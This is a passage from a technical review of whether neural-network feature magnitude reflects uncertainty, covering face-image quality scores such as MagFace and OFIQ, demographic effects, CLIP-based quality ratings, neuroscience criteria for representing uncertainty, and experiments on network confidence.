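Length correlated fairly well with crop size and weakly with human disagreement. The crop result is probably somewhat inflated, because Kirchhof and colleagues used the same correlation on validation images to decide when to stop training. The comparison between losses raises a bigger doubt, because it shows that a correlation with cropping or disagreement can't confirm that length has the right relationship to spread. Hedged instance embeddings recovered nothing about the true concentrations in the simulation but did as well as MCInfoNCE on photographs, and the loss that did best in the simulation did worst on photographs.

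Face recognition also needs a measure that works for people who were not in the training data. In *URL*, Kirchhof and Mucsányi (2023) trained eleven uncertainty methods on ImageNet and tested them on eight other datasets. Methods that estimated the uncertainty of the feature vector, or predicted the network's loss directly, did better than those based on ImageNet class probabilities. Kirchhof and Mucsányi still concluded that getting uncertainty estimates to transfer reliably to new data remained an open challenge.

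### Methods from 2025 and 2026

Recent work keeps the distributions but changes the source of the uncertainty and how a system uses it. *Mixed-Prior Decision Risk for Open-Set Recognition* (2026) takes the von Mises–Fisher distribution from spherical confidence and averages the probabilities of different identities over it, instead of using κ only as a weight. The system can then account for whether the plausible directions all point to one enrolled person or to several. This matters because the same κ could be harmless for a face far from everyone else but lead to a misidentification for one between two enrolled people.

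*DenseFace* (2026) keeps the spherical mutual likelihood score, which adds the two vectors κμ, but uses the local density of embeddings as κ to try to reduce demographic bias. Density depends on which faces are in the collection, so this κ seems closer to familiarity than to image quality.

*Uncertainty-driven Embedding Convolution* (2025) combines vectors from several trained models and counts the more confident ones more heavily, much as Shi and Jain do with several pictures. To measure uncertainty, it estimates which other last-layer weights would also have fitted the training data and how much the vector would change with them. This is epistemic uncertainty, whereas Shi and Jain set out to model noise in the picture.

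*A Step Forward Towards Trustworthy Risk-Aware Facial Retrieval (RA-FR)* (2026) measures uncertainty using either a learned variance or the variation between repeated passes with parts of the network switched off at random. It warns that neither score has a statistical guarantee, and adds a separate stage to control the risk of a failed search.

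## How well magnitude predicts recognition errors and human quality ratings

A quality score is useful to a border agency if discarding low-scoring photographs prevents recognition errors, whatever the score represents. In tests by other research groups, filtering photographs by MagFace's vector length prevents errors nearly as well on average as filtering by the best recent scores, but it does clearly worse when heads are turned. Outside face recognition, the length of one widely used network's vectors correlates only weakly with people's ratings of picture quality.

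### Reading an error-versus-discard curve

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) illustrates the method with eight comparisons, each between two photographs of the same person. The system should accept all eight, but it rejects three. The table sorts the comparisons by the quality score of the newer photograph. The last column gives the false non-match rate if the system discards every photograph that scores lower than the one in that row.

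| Quality | Similarity | Accepted? | Errors among the comparisons kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97 | 0.97 | Yes | 0 of 1 (0%) |
| 94 | 0.91 | Yes | 0 of 2 (0%) |
| 74 | 0.60 | No | 1 of 3 (33%) |
| 68 | 0.85 | Yes | 1 of 4 (25%) |
| 57 | 0.81 | Yes | 1 of 5 (20%) |
| 32 | 0.72 | No | 2 of 6 (33%) |
| 29 | 0.90 | Yes | 2 of 7 (29%) |
| 27 | 0.57 | No | 3 of 8 (38%) |

Reading the last column from the bottom up gives the curve. The error rate starts at 38%. Discarding the worst photograph lowers it to 29%, but discarding the next raises it to 33%, because that photograph would have matched. After three discards the rate is 20%. If the score had ranked the three failures lowest, the rate would be zero at that point. Discarding photographs at random would leave it at about 38% on average.

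The failure at quality 74 may have been due to a poor second photograph in the pair or a change in the person's appearance, rather than an inaccurate score.

In larger tests, researchers set the similarity threshold so that, for example, one impostor pair in 1,000 passes. They often summarise the curve by the area under it, with a smaller area being better. Some measure the area only up to a discard rate of 30%, since a system that turned away most travellers would be little use.

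### Magnitude against other quality scores

In Meng and colleagues' own tests, MagFace outperformed SER-FIQ, a score based on the stability of a face's vector. Later comparisons also include newer scores.

CR-FIQA predicts a face's certainty ratio, which is the face's cosine similarity to its own person's centre divided by 1 plus its similarity to the nearest wrong centre. A face with similarities of 0.7 and 0.2 has a ratio of 0.7/1.2, or 0.58, while one with 0.4 and 0.3 has a ratio of 0.31. New faces have no centre, so an extra output learns during training to predict the ratio from the image. The length of a MagFace feature vector also depends on closeness to the right centre and distance from the wrong ones, but CR-FIQA makes the certainty ratio an explicit training target.

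eDifFIQA is a fast network that imitates a slower method, which uses an image-generating model to test how robust a face's vector is. Atzori, Boutros and Damer (2025), in *ViT-FIQA*, add a "quality token" to a vision transformer. The token is an extra vector that gathers information from every part of the face, and the network learns to turn it into a prediction of the certainty ratio.

They compared these scores on seven datasets. The table shows the area under the full curve, multiplied by 1,000, with ArcFace as the matcher and a threshold that wrongly accepts one impostor pair in 1,000. The average includes Adience and CALFW, which have no column in the table, but excludes XQLFW.

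| Score | LFW (everyday photos) | AgeDB-30 (age gaps) | CFP-FP (frontal and profile) | CPLFW (varied poses) | XQLFW (good and poor photos) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| eDifFIQA | 1.4 | 14.8 | 4.9 | 34.2 | 191.7 | 22.3 |
| CR-FIQA | 2.3 | 15.9 | 5.0 | 36.0 | 208.4 | 23.5 |
| ViT-FIQA | 2.3 | 17.7 | 5.7 | 36.6 | 186.4 | 23.5 |
| SER-FIQ | 2.3 | 16.7 | 6.5 | 38.9 | 181.2 | 24.4 |
| MagFace length | 1.6 | 15.6 | 7.3 | 49.2 | 402.2 | 25.2 |
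| Shi and Jain's variance | 3.0 | 21.8 | 28.7 | 134.3 | 356.9 | 47.2 |
| BRISQUE | 4.3 | 40.0 | 34.4 | 175.5 | 667.9 | 64.4 |

MagFace's average area is 13% larger than eDifFIQA's, but the gap varies greatly between datasets. Vector length did well on everyday photographs and on pairs of photographs taken years apart. On CPLFW, where pose varies, MagFace's area was 44% larger than eDifFIQA's. MagFace tends to give profile faces shorter vectors, but vector length apparently doesn't identify failures caused by pose as well as the newer scores do.

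XQLFW, which pairs good photographs with much poorer ones, produced the largest gap. The dataset's quality labels come from SER-FIQ, which gives SER-FIQ an unfair advantage. CR-FIQA and eDifFIQA also had only about half of MagFace's area on XQLFW, although their scores could share some of SER-FIQ's biases.

The order of the leading scores is not very stable. At a stricter threshold, which accepts one impostor pair in 10,000, MagFace's average was 33.2 and SER-FIQ's was 33.3. Atzori and colleagues had no stake in MagFace, but two of them, Boutros and Damer, had helped develop CR-FIQA, a competing score, so their test is not fully independent.

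A comparison from September 2026 also found that length did worst when poses varied. Belabbaci and colleagues measured the area over the first 30% of discards for ten scores, including one from their own DQM-Face network. MagFace came fourth on LFW, seventh on Adience and XQLFW, and last on CPLFW. On XQLFW, the nine existing scores had nearly equal areas, between 0.154 and 0.164, and MagFace did slightly better than SER-FIQ and CR-FIQA. The large disadvantage MagFace had on XQLFW in the other test may therefore come mostly from higher discard rates, though the two tests also used different networks for matching.

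DQM-Face's score, the average of vector length and a learned score, did best of the ten on every dataset. On XQLFW, a version trained with the learned score alone did slightly better, with a lower area of 0.135 instead of 0.137. DQM-Face had an advantage because the same network produced its quality scores and the vectors used for matching. A fairer test of length would have included the length of DQM-Face's own vectors as an eleventh score. Without that score, the comparison can't separate the benefit of the learned score from the benefit of using the same network for both jobs.

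### Adjusting similarity scores with QMagFace

Instead of discarding photographs, a system can take their quality into account when it compares them. Terhörst, Ihlefeld and colleagues, in *QMagFace*, adjust the cosine similarity s of two faces using the smaller of their two MagFace magnitudes, q:

adjusted score = s + q × min(0, βs − α).

α and β come from finding the adjustment that misses the fewest genuine pairs at each of many thresholds, then fitting a straight line to those adjustments. For the 100-layer MagFace network, α is 0.0774 and β is 0.1259, so the formula changes only the scores of pairs with a similarity below about 0.61. The table applies the formula to three similarities.

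| Cosine similarity | Adjusted score, smaller magnitude 20 | Adjusted score, smaller magnitude 35 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| 0.50 | 0.21 | −0.01 |
| 0.40 | −0.14 | −0.55 |

Two good photographs of the same person should be very similar, so a similarity of 0.5 between two good photographs suggests that they show different people. If one photograph is poor, its quality could explain the low similarity, so the formula subtracts less. The same reasoning applies to Shi and Jain's mutual likelihood score when two vectors are far apart.

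Unlike their score, QMagFace does not correct pairs whose similarity is wrongly high, such as badly degraded photographs of different people. It leaves any similarity above 0.61 unchanged, however short the vectors are, so such a pair would still be accepted as a match.

With the 100-layer network, the adjustment raised accuracy from 98.36% to 98.74% on CFP-FP and from 98.18% to 98.50% on AgeDB-30. On ColorFeret, a collection of portraits in many poses, it cut the false non-match rate from 4.79% to 4.41% with the threshold set to accept one impostor pair in 1,000. With an 18-layer network, it raised the same rate from 22.09% to 22.95%. Terhörst and colleagues attribute such failures to the smaller networks' less accurate quality estimates.

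Accuracy on XQLFW rose only from 83.90% to 83.95%, a gain of three correct pairs out of 6,000. This is surprising because the dataset was built around differences in quality. A likely reason is that every pair contains a poor photograph, so the smaller magnitude is low in every pair and the formula treats most pairs alike.

Terhörst and his co-authors also report that the benefit shrinks at very strict thresholds, such as those that accept only one impostor pair in ten million. For video, the magnitude they get by combining frames doesn't reflect well how useful the combined vector is.

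### Length and utility among better photographs

*FunFace* (April 2026) compared AdaFace magnitudes with estimated utility on XQLFW images, and the results suggest that the relationship changes direction. Larger magnitudes went with higher estimated utility among the low-utility images, but with lower estimated utility among the better ones. If this is right, magnitude could help a system reject its worst photographs but mislead it when choosing the best of several good ones.

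The utility estimates came from eDifFIQA, CLIB-FIQA and CR-FIQA. All three learned to predict usefulness and could make similar mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. FunFace also comes from researchers who had helped develop two of them. A discard curve based on AdaFace's feature magnitude would have tested the magnitude against actual matching errors, but the paper includes curves only for CR-FIQA and BRISQUE.

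Those curves show that perceptual quality can predict utility poorly. AdaFace's false non-match rate rose when the researchers discarded the XQLFW images with the worst BRISQUE scores, but gradually fell when they discarded images by CR-FIQA score. The correlation Kim and colleagues reported between AdaFace's feature length and BRISQUE is therefore weak evidence about whether length predicts recognition errors.

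FunFace's loss combines feature length with the certainty ratio. On TinyFace, the network ranked the right person first in 73.31% of searches with 10% of the weight on length, and in 72.32% with 90% on length. AdaFace, which uses only length, scored 72.99% with the same training images, so adding the certainty ratio brings a small and uneven gain.

### Standards and deployed systems

*Information technology — Biometric sample quality — Part 5* (ISO/IEC, 2025) specifies a unified quality score for the whole image and separate measures such as sharpness, even lighting and whether the eyes are open. The reference software, OFIQ, computes the unified score with a 50-layer MagFace network (Busch, 2024, *Open Source Face Image Quality (OFIQ)*). Its developers chose algorithms for their accuracy, low computing requirements and permissive licences, so they might have rejected a slightly more accurate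 but slower score.

The separate measures exist because a traveller can't tell from a low overall score what to change. A short vector could result from a turned head, a dark room or a scarf.

In November 2024, Busch listed enrolment for the European Entry/Exit System at German airports among the first operational uses of OFIQ, but did not say whether staff there act on the unified score, the separate measures or both. In January 2026, Biometric Update's *Face biometrics image quality assessment tool maturing as eu-LISA plans integration* reported that eu-LISA, the agency that runs the EU's large border databases and now maintains OFIQ, planned to use the software but had not yet connected it to those systems. A second version, with better accuracy and a check for motion blur, was in development.

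Official evaluations differ on how useful the unified score is. NIST's *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Quality* tests both overall scores and detectors for specific defects. Busch described OFIQ as the best algorithm on NIST's curve for predicting low recognition scores, and repeated this in January 2026. But Biometric Update's *Daon, Pixel in image quality pole positions as paused NIST biometric tests resume* reported in September 2025 that the German institute Fraunhofer IGD led the category for discarding 1% of images. Which algorithm is best may depend on the test and the discard rate.

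A study for the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) tested OFIQ with 16 commercial recognition systems and found its usefulness "extremely limited" for the department's purposes, according to Biometric Update's *DHS study suggests OFIQ value extremely limited for its biometrics use cases*. Busch replied that the dataset's size and the choice of recognition systems made the study less relevant to OFIQ's users.

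Both findings could be correct. If a modern system fails on very few of the photographs an agency collects, a quality score can prevent only a few errors. Those failures may also come from ageing, or from weaknesses in the system that a MagFace network doesn't share. An agency would therefore need an error-versus-discard curve for its own cameras and matching software before it could rely on NIST's ranking.

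### Differences between demographic groups

Quality scores can disadvantage some groups, because people whose photographs score low have to try again or wait for manual checks. In a July 2024 test of OFIQ, the biometrics company IDEMIA (2024) compared how many photographs from different groups the software would discard. For skin tone, IDEMIA set each threshold to discard 1% of the photographs of lighter-skinned people, then counted how many photographs of darker-skinned people it would discard.

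The unified score and the measure of neutral expression disadvantaged women. The measures of brightness and dynamic range did much worse on darker skin. IDEMIA did not list the unified score among the measures with a severe skin-tone problem, but in November 2024 Busch still called its variation across skin tones an open research question.

Judging whether the quality score is biased requires each group's recognition error rate as well as its discard rate. If women's photographs in the test caused more recognition errors, an accurate utility score would discard more of them, and the unfairness would come from the recognition system. If error rates were equal, discarding more of the women's photographs would mean the quality score was biased.

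Vector length could also affect groups differently through training. *Quality-Aware Prototype Memory for Face Representation Learning* (Smirnov, Galyuk and Lukyanets, 2023) computes each person's class centre as an average of several photographs, and one version of the method gives more weight to photographs with longer vectors. The table shows accuracy on RFW, a benchmark that divides faces into four ethnic groups. The method in the last row weights photographs by how much their vectors differ from those of unrecognisable faces.

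| Weighting | African | Asian | Indian | Caucasian | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 92.52 | 93.25 | 95.09 | 96.90 | 94.13 |
| Vector length | 92.22 | 93.04 | 95.15 | 97.12 | 94.13 |
| Distance from unrecognisable faces | 92.72 | 93.87 | 95.44 | 97.31 | 94.56 |

Weighting by length left average accuracy on RFW unchanged but widened the gap between the Caucasian and African groups from 4.4 to 4.9 points. It raised accuracy on XQLFW, an image-quality benchmark, from 89.72% to 90.35%, so testing on XQLFW alone would have shown only an improvement. The changes on RFW are small enough to be chance, since Smirnov and colleagues averaged results over several late stages of training rather than over separate training runs. But they show how accuracy can fall for some groups while the average stays the same.

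### Human ratings and Magnitude-Aware CLIP

Comparing feature magnitude with human quality ratings tests a different claim, that magnitude reflects how good an image looks. Draganov and colleagues linked magnitude to disagreement over labels, but that disagreement was about what the image showed, not how clear it was.

In *Beyond Cosine Similarity*, Liao, Wu and colleagues (2025) use the image vectors that CLIP, an image–text model, produces before rescaling them to length 1. An existing method, CLIP-IQA, measures an image's similarity to the phrases "a good photo" and "a bad photo" and converts the two similarities into a score with softmax. Liao and colleagues noticed that images of very different quality could get nearly the same score, while their vector lengths differed.

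The raw length of a feature vector also varied with the subject of a picture, even at similar quality. To reduce this effect, the Magnitude-Aware CLIP method divides the absolute value of each feature by the standard deviation of all the absolute values in that vector. It then replaces each result x with 2(√(x + 1) − 1), a Box–Cox transformation that compresses large values, and averages the transformed values.

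Dividing by the standard deviation removes the effect of the vector's overall length. Doubling every feature also doubles the standard deviation, so the score stays the same, apart from the effect of a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The score mainly reflects how evenly the feature values are spread, so despite the method's name, a longer vector can have a lower "magnitude" score. For example, (2, 4, 4, 6) has length 8.5 and scores 1.88, while (1, 1, 1, 13) has length 13.1 and scores 0.57.

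To combine this feature score with the text score, the method subtracts the feature score from the text score to get a difference Δ. It then applies softmax to 1 + Δ and 0.6 − Δ to get the weights for the text score and the feature score, respectively. If the two scores are equal, the text score gets 60% of the weight. If the text score is lower by 0.5, it gets 35%. Liao and colleagues intend this to shift weight to the features when distortion makes the text comparison unreliable.

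The table gives rank correlations with average human ratings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. CSIQ contains artificially distorted pictures, while CLIVE and KonIQ-10k contain photographs with natural defects.

| Score | CSIQ | CLIVE | KonIQ-10k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Euclidean length | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.35 |
| Normalised feature score | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.56 |
| Text score | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
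| Text and normalised feature scores combined | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.77 |

Feature length alone predicted human ratings poorly, and the feature score that predicted them better no longer measures length. The paper's results therefore give little support to its claim that magnitude has a "strong correlation" with perceptual quality. The feature score contains information that the text score lacks, since combining the two improved the correlation on all six main datasets, by 0.02 to 0.08.

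The adaptive weights contributed almost nothing to that gain. On CSIQ, a fixed mixture of 80% text score and 20% feature score had a correlation of 0.736, compared with 0.737 for the adaptive version. The gain depends on the network. On KonIQ-10k, the combination raised the correlation by 0.08 with a 50-layer CLIP network but by less than 0.02 with a 101-layer one.

### Why natural images can't isolate quality

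A good discard curve or a high correlation with human ratings does not show which property of the images affects feature magnitude, because several properties tend to occur together in ordinary collections. For instance, surveillance cameras produce faces that are small, blurred, turned away and seen from above, and such faces are also rare in training sets built from photographs of celebrities.

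Suppose a feature vector's length depended only on pose, with frontal faces at 34 and profiles at 28, the typical values Meng and colleagues found on CFP-FP. If 80% of the sharp photographs in a collection were frontal, but only 20% of the blurred ones were, the sharp photographs would average 32.8 and the blurred ones 29.2, even though blur had no effect on length. If profiles also caused most of the matching errors, discarding short vectors would lower the error rate, and length would look like a successful detector of blur.

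Comparing only frontal faces would remove this error but not the others. Blurred frontal faces may be rarer in the training data than sharp ones, so their shorter vectors could reflect unfamiliarity. Content causes a similar problem in general photographs, because a picture of a foggy field contains fewer edges than one of a market stall even when both are technically perfect. A larger benchmark would estimate these correlations more precisely, but it couldn't separate the effects of properties that vary together.

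## Tests that separate uncertainty from signal strength

Signal strength and certainty can come apart even in an image with a single pixel. Suppose the pixel's true value is +c for one class and −c for the other, the classes are equally common, and the camera adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. If the camera records the value x, the log-odds of the positive class (the logarithm of its probability divided by that of the other class) are

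[(x + c)² − (x − c)²] / 2σ² = 2cx/σ².

The probability of the positive class is 1/(1 + e^(−log-odds)). If c, σ and x are all 1, the log-odds are 2 and the probability is 0.88.

A classifier trained only on images with c = σ = 1 would use 2x as the log-odds for every image. The table compares this fixed readout with the correct probability for two altered images.

| Image | c | σ | x | Correct probability | Fixed readout |
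|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Twice the noise | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.62 | 0.88 |
| Stored values halved | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.73 |

Doubling the noise makes a recorded value of 1 much weaker evidence but doesn't change the readout. Halving every value in the stored image lowers the readout, even though no information is lost because the signal and noise shrink together.

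Signal strength can measure certainty as long as the noise and the scale of the stored values stay the same. At the original scale, an image with x = 0.5 has a correct probability of 0.73. The halved image also has x = 0.5, but its correct probability is 0.88, so no rule that uses x alone can give the correct probability for both. Varying the contrast c does less harm if the noise is constant, because a larger x then still means a higher probability.

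Training on images with different noise levels wouldn't solve the problem. If half of the training images had σ = 1 and half had σ = 2, the best rule based on x alone would give 0.77 at x = 1, which is too low for the cleaner images and too high for the noisier ones. A real network could do better by estimating the noise from other pixels, such as those in a flat patch of background. Experiments are needed to determine whether its feature length reflects such an estimate.

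### Four criteria from neuroscience

Neuroscientists face the same problem when they look for uncertainty in brain activity. *Studying the neural representations of uncertainty* (Walker, Pohl and colleagues, 2022) treats uncertainty as a property of an observer's belief about some feature of the world. Its main example is a person judging the tilt of a striped pattern. Low contrast makes the tilt harder to judge, so activity that changes with contrast might represent uncertainty about the tilt or just the contrast. The paper reviews four criteria for telling the difference, which apply equally well to feature magnitude.

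Sensitivity means that the activity changes when uncertainty changes. Magnitude meets this criterion in many networks, since vectors tend to be shorter for cropped images, images that people disagree about, and images that the network gets wrong. But Walker and colleagues treat each criterion as a matter of degree, and some of these relationships are weak.

Specificity means that the activity still follows uncertainty when other properties, such as contrast, stay fixed. One test is to create uncertainty in two unrelated ways. Walker and colleagues describe an experiment in which people judged the direction of moving dots. The researchers varied the strength of the motion and how close its direction was to the boundary between two categories, and the brain signal followed uncertainty when either one was fixed. The closest result for magnitude comes from Kang and colleagues' network, in which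 rotating a digit shortened its features, but the rotated digit's unfamiliarity could explain that.

A measure of uncertainty should also stay the same when something irrelevant to uncertainty changes. Magnitude fails this test in a network without biases, where dimming an image shortens every vector but doesn't change the predicted class. It did better in the network that Das and Chaudhari tested, where halving the contrast didn't shorten the vectors overall. Magnitude can also fail when the subject changes, since Liao and colleagues found that the lengths of CLIP's vectors varied with a picture's subject even among pictures of similar quality.

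The last criterion is functionality: the activity must affect behaviour. Feature length affects an ordinary classifier's confidence and the weight of each picture in MagFace's averages, but not comparisons by cosine similarity. A functional role alone doesn't show that the activity represents uncertainty. In the halved image above, signal strength determines the output probability and makes it wrong.

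The strictest test that Walker and colleagues describe keeps the image fixed and checks whether the uncertainty read from brain activity still predicts the person's behavior. This works because brain activity varies between viewings of the same image. A trained network normally produces the same vector every time, so researchers need a different test. They can change the vector's length directly without changing its direction, which is a cleaner intervention than most brain experiments allow.

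Walker and colleagues also distinguish between correlational studies, which look for any activity that varies with uncertainty, and code-driven studies, which start from a theory of how the activity encodes a belief. Most research on magnitude is correlational. The exceptions are models that use magnitude as a concentration parameter, because they specify how widely feature directions should scatter at each magnitude.

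### When a stronger response does mean more certainty

In 2006, Wei Ji Ma and colleagues proposed probabilistic population codes, a theory of the brain that gives a reason why response strength would indicate certainty.

Imagine a group of neurons that each respond most to a particular tilt. When the tilt is s, neuron i fires g f_i(s) times on average, where f_i peaks at the neuron's preferred tilt s_i, and the gain g multiplies the responses of all the neurons. Suppose the neurons fire independently with Poisson noise, for which the variance equals the mean. If neuron i actually fires r_i times, the log-likelihood of tilt s is

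Σ_i r_i ln f_i(s) − g Σ_i f_i(s) + a constant.

If the preferred tilts cover the whole range evenly, the second term is the same for every s and can be dropped. For bell-shaped response curves of width w, and no prior reason to expect one tilt over another, the belief about s is then a Gaussian with

mean = Σ_i r_i s_i / Σ_i r_i and variance = w² / Σ_i r_i.

The total number of spikes therefore determines the certainty. With w = 20°, 16 spikes give a standard deviation of 5° and 64 spikes give 2.5°. A higher gain also increases the magnitude of the vector of spike counts, so in this system a larger magnitude means a more certain belief.

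The result depends on where the noise comes from. With Poisson noise, quadrupling the gain quadruples the signal but only doubles the standard deviation of the noise, so the signal-to-noise ratio doubles. But if a later stage multiplied the finished spike counts by four, a count of 16 would become 64 without adding any information, and the formula would give a standard deviation that is too small, the opposite of its error for the halved image.

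A photograph's brightness is only sometimes a guide to its signal-to-noise ratio. The number of photons that reach a camera sensor also has Poisson noise, so a picture taken in a quarter of the light has half the signal-to-noise ratio, and a shorter feature vector could be appropriate. But if software darkens a well-lit photograph afterwards, it scales the signal and the noise together. Many cameras also amplify a dim picture to normal brightness without removing its noise. A feature length that followed brightness would be too short for the darkened photograph and too long for the amplified one.

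### Three ways to build the test images

*Comparing Bayesian and non-Bayesian accounts of human confidence reports* argues that testing whether people take their uncertainty into account requires varying both what the evidence indicates and how reliable it is. Three kinds of image would allow the same test for feature magnitude.

An experimenter can vary noise without changing the mean or contrast by blending a photograph with a noise pattern that has the same mean and standard deviation. For example, if the deviations from the mean are weighted by 0.8 for the photograph and 0.6 for the noise, the blend keeps the original variance because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, provided the two are uncorrelated. A scrambled copy of the photograph, with the same amount of coarse and fine variation but no recognisable shapes, would be a better noise pattern than ordinary grain, which adds extra fine detail. The blend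 must also stay within the valid pixel range, since clipping would change the contrast.

Varying contrast while preserving information is simpler in principle. The experimenter scales the pixel values around a fixed grey and passes them to the network as decimals, without rounding or clipping. Anyone who knew the grey value and the scaling factor could then recover the original image exactly.

To test ambiguity without image damage, the experimenter needs sharp images that fit two classes equally well, such as a computer-generated face halfway between two people. People's answers should split about evenly between the two classes, which would confirm that the image is ambiguous and not just odd. Draganov and colleagues' comparison with human disagreement used ordinary pictures, not ones built to be ambiguous.

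| Test | If length follows signal strength | If length follows uncertainty about the class | If length follows familiarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| More noise, same mean and contrast | Little change | Falls | Falls, unless training included such noise |
| Lower contrast, no information lost | Falls | No change | Falls only outside the training range |
| Sharp image halfway between two classes | Stays long | Falls | Falls, unless training included such images |

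The predictions in the signal-strength column are based on the assumption that the input's pixel contrast determines how strongly the network responds. If the vector's length instead reflects how strongly an image activates the patterns the network has learned, noise should shorten the vector, as it would under uncertainty, because it obscures those patterns. The noise test then couldn't distinguish signal strength from uncertainty, but the other two tests still could.

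Separating familiarity from uncertainty requires training the network twice, once with the altered images and once without. If noisy images had short vectors in the network trained without noise and long ones in the network trained with it, even though both networks made about as many mistakes on them, length would reflect familiarity. If the vectors were short in both networks, uncertainty would be the better explanation.

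### Confidence at equal accuracy

Webb, Miyoshi and colleagues (2023), in *Natural statistics support a rational account of confidence biases*, ran a test very close to these designs, but they measured a network's confidence output instead of its feature length. Their networks use the same features to identify the image and to estimate the probability that this answer is right. The researchers varied both image contrast and the amount of noise during training.

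They then compared low-contrast images with little noise to high-contrast images with a lot of noise, choosing the levels so that the networks were equally accurate on both, at about 55% for handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 photographs. The networks were more confident about the high-contrast images, even though they were no more accurate on them. People have the same bias. It also appeared in networks that learned from rewards to judge the tilt of a pattern. These networks could skip a question for a small guaranteed reward, and they skipped less often when contrast and noise were both high.

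To find the cause, Webb and colleagues trained new digit networks on different mixtures of contrast and noise, 100 networks for each mixture.

| What varied between training images | Confidence at high contrast and high noise, compared with low contrast and low noise |
|---|---|
| Contrast and noise independently | 0.05 higher |
| Contrast only | 0.27 higher |
| Noise only | Lower |
| Contrast and noise in a fixed ratio | No difference |

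The single-pixel example explains this pattern. When only contrast varied in training, a stronger signal always meant a better chance of being right, so relying on signal strength worked well. It failed only when the test images had a different amount of noise. When only noise varied, the networks could learn to use the noise level instead, and they became too confident about faint, low-noise images. Each strategy generally worked best on the kind of images used in training, which supports Webb and colleagues' view that the bias is a reasonable adaptation to the training data.

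Webb and colleagues added the noise after setting the contrast, so low contrast reduced the information in their images, as low gain does in a population of Poisson neurons. Their experiment doesn't test what happens when software dims a finished photograph.

In another of their tests, networks had to decide which of two overlaid digits, such as a 4 and a 6, had the higher contrast. Raising the contrast of both digits made the networks more confident even when accuracy stayed the same. The evidence for the wrong answer also grew, but it didn't lower confidence enough to offset the added evidence for the right one. If feature length behaved the same way, a vivid but ambiguous image would get a long vector.

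Webb and colleagues also multiplied the activity of the first layer by 0.01 in trained networks. The networks could still tell digits apart well, but their confidence fell and no longer distinguished right answers from wrong ones. They meant this to model blindsight, in which people with damage to the visual cortex respond correctly to things they say they can't see. This test resembles the halved image, except that the scaling happens inside the network, where later biases and stored normalisation values keep their original size.

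The last hidden layer shows how confidence might relate to feature magnitude. In networks that classified images as one of two digits, more than 97% of the variation in this layer lay along two directions. Position along the first predicted the chosen digit, and position along the second explained 90% of the variation in the network's confidence output. The second coordinate was roughly the absolute value of the first, so the images formed a V, with the least certain ones near its point. Distance from that point would track confidence quite well, but feature magnitude is distance from the origin, which may lie elsewhere, and Webb and colleagues didn't report magnitudes.

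Their explanation probably doesn't cover all of human confidence. *Paradoxical evidence weighting in confidence judgments for detection and discrimination* tested four models of rational observers, two of which reproduced people's bias towards strong evidence. None of the four explained why people who were asked whether a bright stimulus was present became more confident when another stimulus was unusually dark.

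### Ambiguous photographs and unfamiliar datasets

The CIFAR-10 experiment by Kirchhof and colleagues comes closer to testing magnitude itself, because their network used vector length as its measure of certainty. Cropping a photograph removes information but has little systematic effect on the contrast of what remains, so contrast alone can't easily explain the fairly strong correlation they found between vector length and crop size. Familiarity could still explain some of it, since a tight crop may look unlike the training images.

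When Kirchhof and colleagues trained the network with only the standard CIFAR-10 label for each image, which doesn't show whether people disagreed, vector length still correlated with human disagreement (0.28) and crop size (0.69). These correlations were almost the same as with labels drawn from many people's answers. Discarding the images with the shortest vectors also made the remaining ones more likely to have a nearest neighbour of the same class.

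Kirchhof and colleagues' theory assumes that the directions that could have produced a given image are clustered around a single peak. In simulations, the method still worked when the distribution differed somewhat from the assumed shape. The rank correlation between the true and predicted spread was 0.75 with the von Mises–Fisher distribution the theory assumes, 0.70 with a Gaussian and 0.66 with a more sharply peaked Laplace distribution. All three distributions have a single peak, and the researchers left to future work the two-peaked case, in which an image could show either of two quite different things.

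A single length has a serious problem when the distribution of directions has two peaks. Suppose a sharp photograph is equally likely to show either of two people, whose ideal directions are 60° apart. The mean direction is 30° from each, so the average cosine is 0.87. In 512 dimensions, the best-fitting concentration is then about 1,770, compared with about 341 for an average cosine of 0.5. The vector should therefore be long, because nearly all other directions have been ruled out, yet the two people are still equally likely. Even a length that accurately described the spread of directions could miss the uncertainty about which person is shown.

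Kirchhof and colleagues also used the distributions to find a region for each photograph that should contain its true direction 95% of the time. The region for a clear picture contained only images of the same class, while the region for one ambiguous picture of a cat also included dogs. These examples are useful illustrations, but they can't show whether the regions are the right size, because nobody knows the true direction of a real photograph.

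The URL benchmark by Kirchhof and Mucsányi tests whether uncertainty estimates still work on datasets that the network was not trained on. It matches each image with the most similar other image, and the match is right if both belong to the same class. The score is the probability that an image with a wrong match gets a higher uncertainty than one with a right match, so 0.5 is chance.

All the images in each ranking come from the same new dataset, so they should differ less in familiarity than a mixture of old and new images would. This makes the benchmark a better test of uncertainty than the usual task of detecting unfamiliar images. The two abilities seem distinct, because methods that detected unfamiliar images well did not necessarily rank uncertainty well.

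The MCInfoNCE loss from Kirchhof and colleagues' other paper had the best average score, 0.569, followed by a network with an extra output that predicts the network's loss, at 0.568. An ordinary classifier trained on the new classes reached 0.68. Most of the models scored above 0.7 on familiar data (ImageNet), but those scores barely correlated with their scores on new datasets (rank correlation 0.09). The scores on new datasets correlated more strongly with how often a model gave a cropped image a higher uncertainty than the original (0.54).

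One baseline was plain vector length, which Kirchhof and Mucsányi measured in a network trained with InfoNCE, a contrastive loss like SimCLR's. They report that the baselines failed on the new datasets. But the printed formula sets uncertainty equal to length rather than its inverse, so long vectors would count as uncertain. This may be only a notation error, but if the code did the same, the poor score would be weak evidence about whether short vectors indicate uncertainty.

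### Uncertainty estimates with a stated meaning

Two systems from 2026 predict uncertainty in units that experimenters can check. BEiTScore++ (Gomes, Martins and Zerva, 2026) rates, on a scale from 0 to 1, how well a caption describes an image. It also gives an interval that should contain the human rating 90% of the time. The training loss for this interval is its width plus 20 times the distance by which the human rating falls outside it, which favors narrow intervals that rarely miss the rating.

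After a further adjustment on separate data, the larger version's intervals contained between 64% and 97% of the human ratings on five benchmarks. The lowest figure is well short of the intended 90%, but the test makes that error visible. Raw feature length can't be checked this way unless someone first specifies how it should relate to error or spread.

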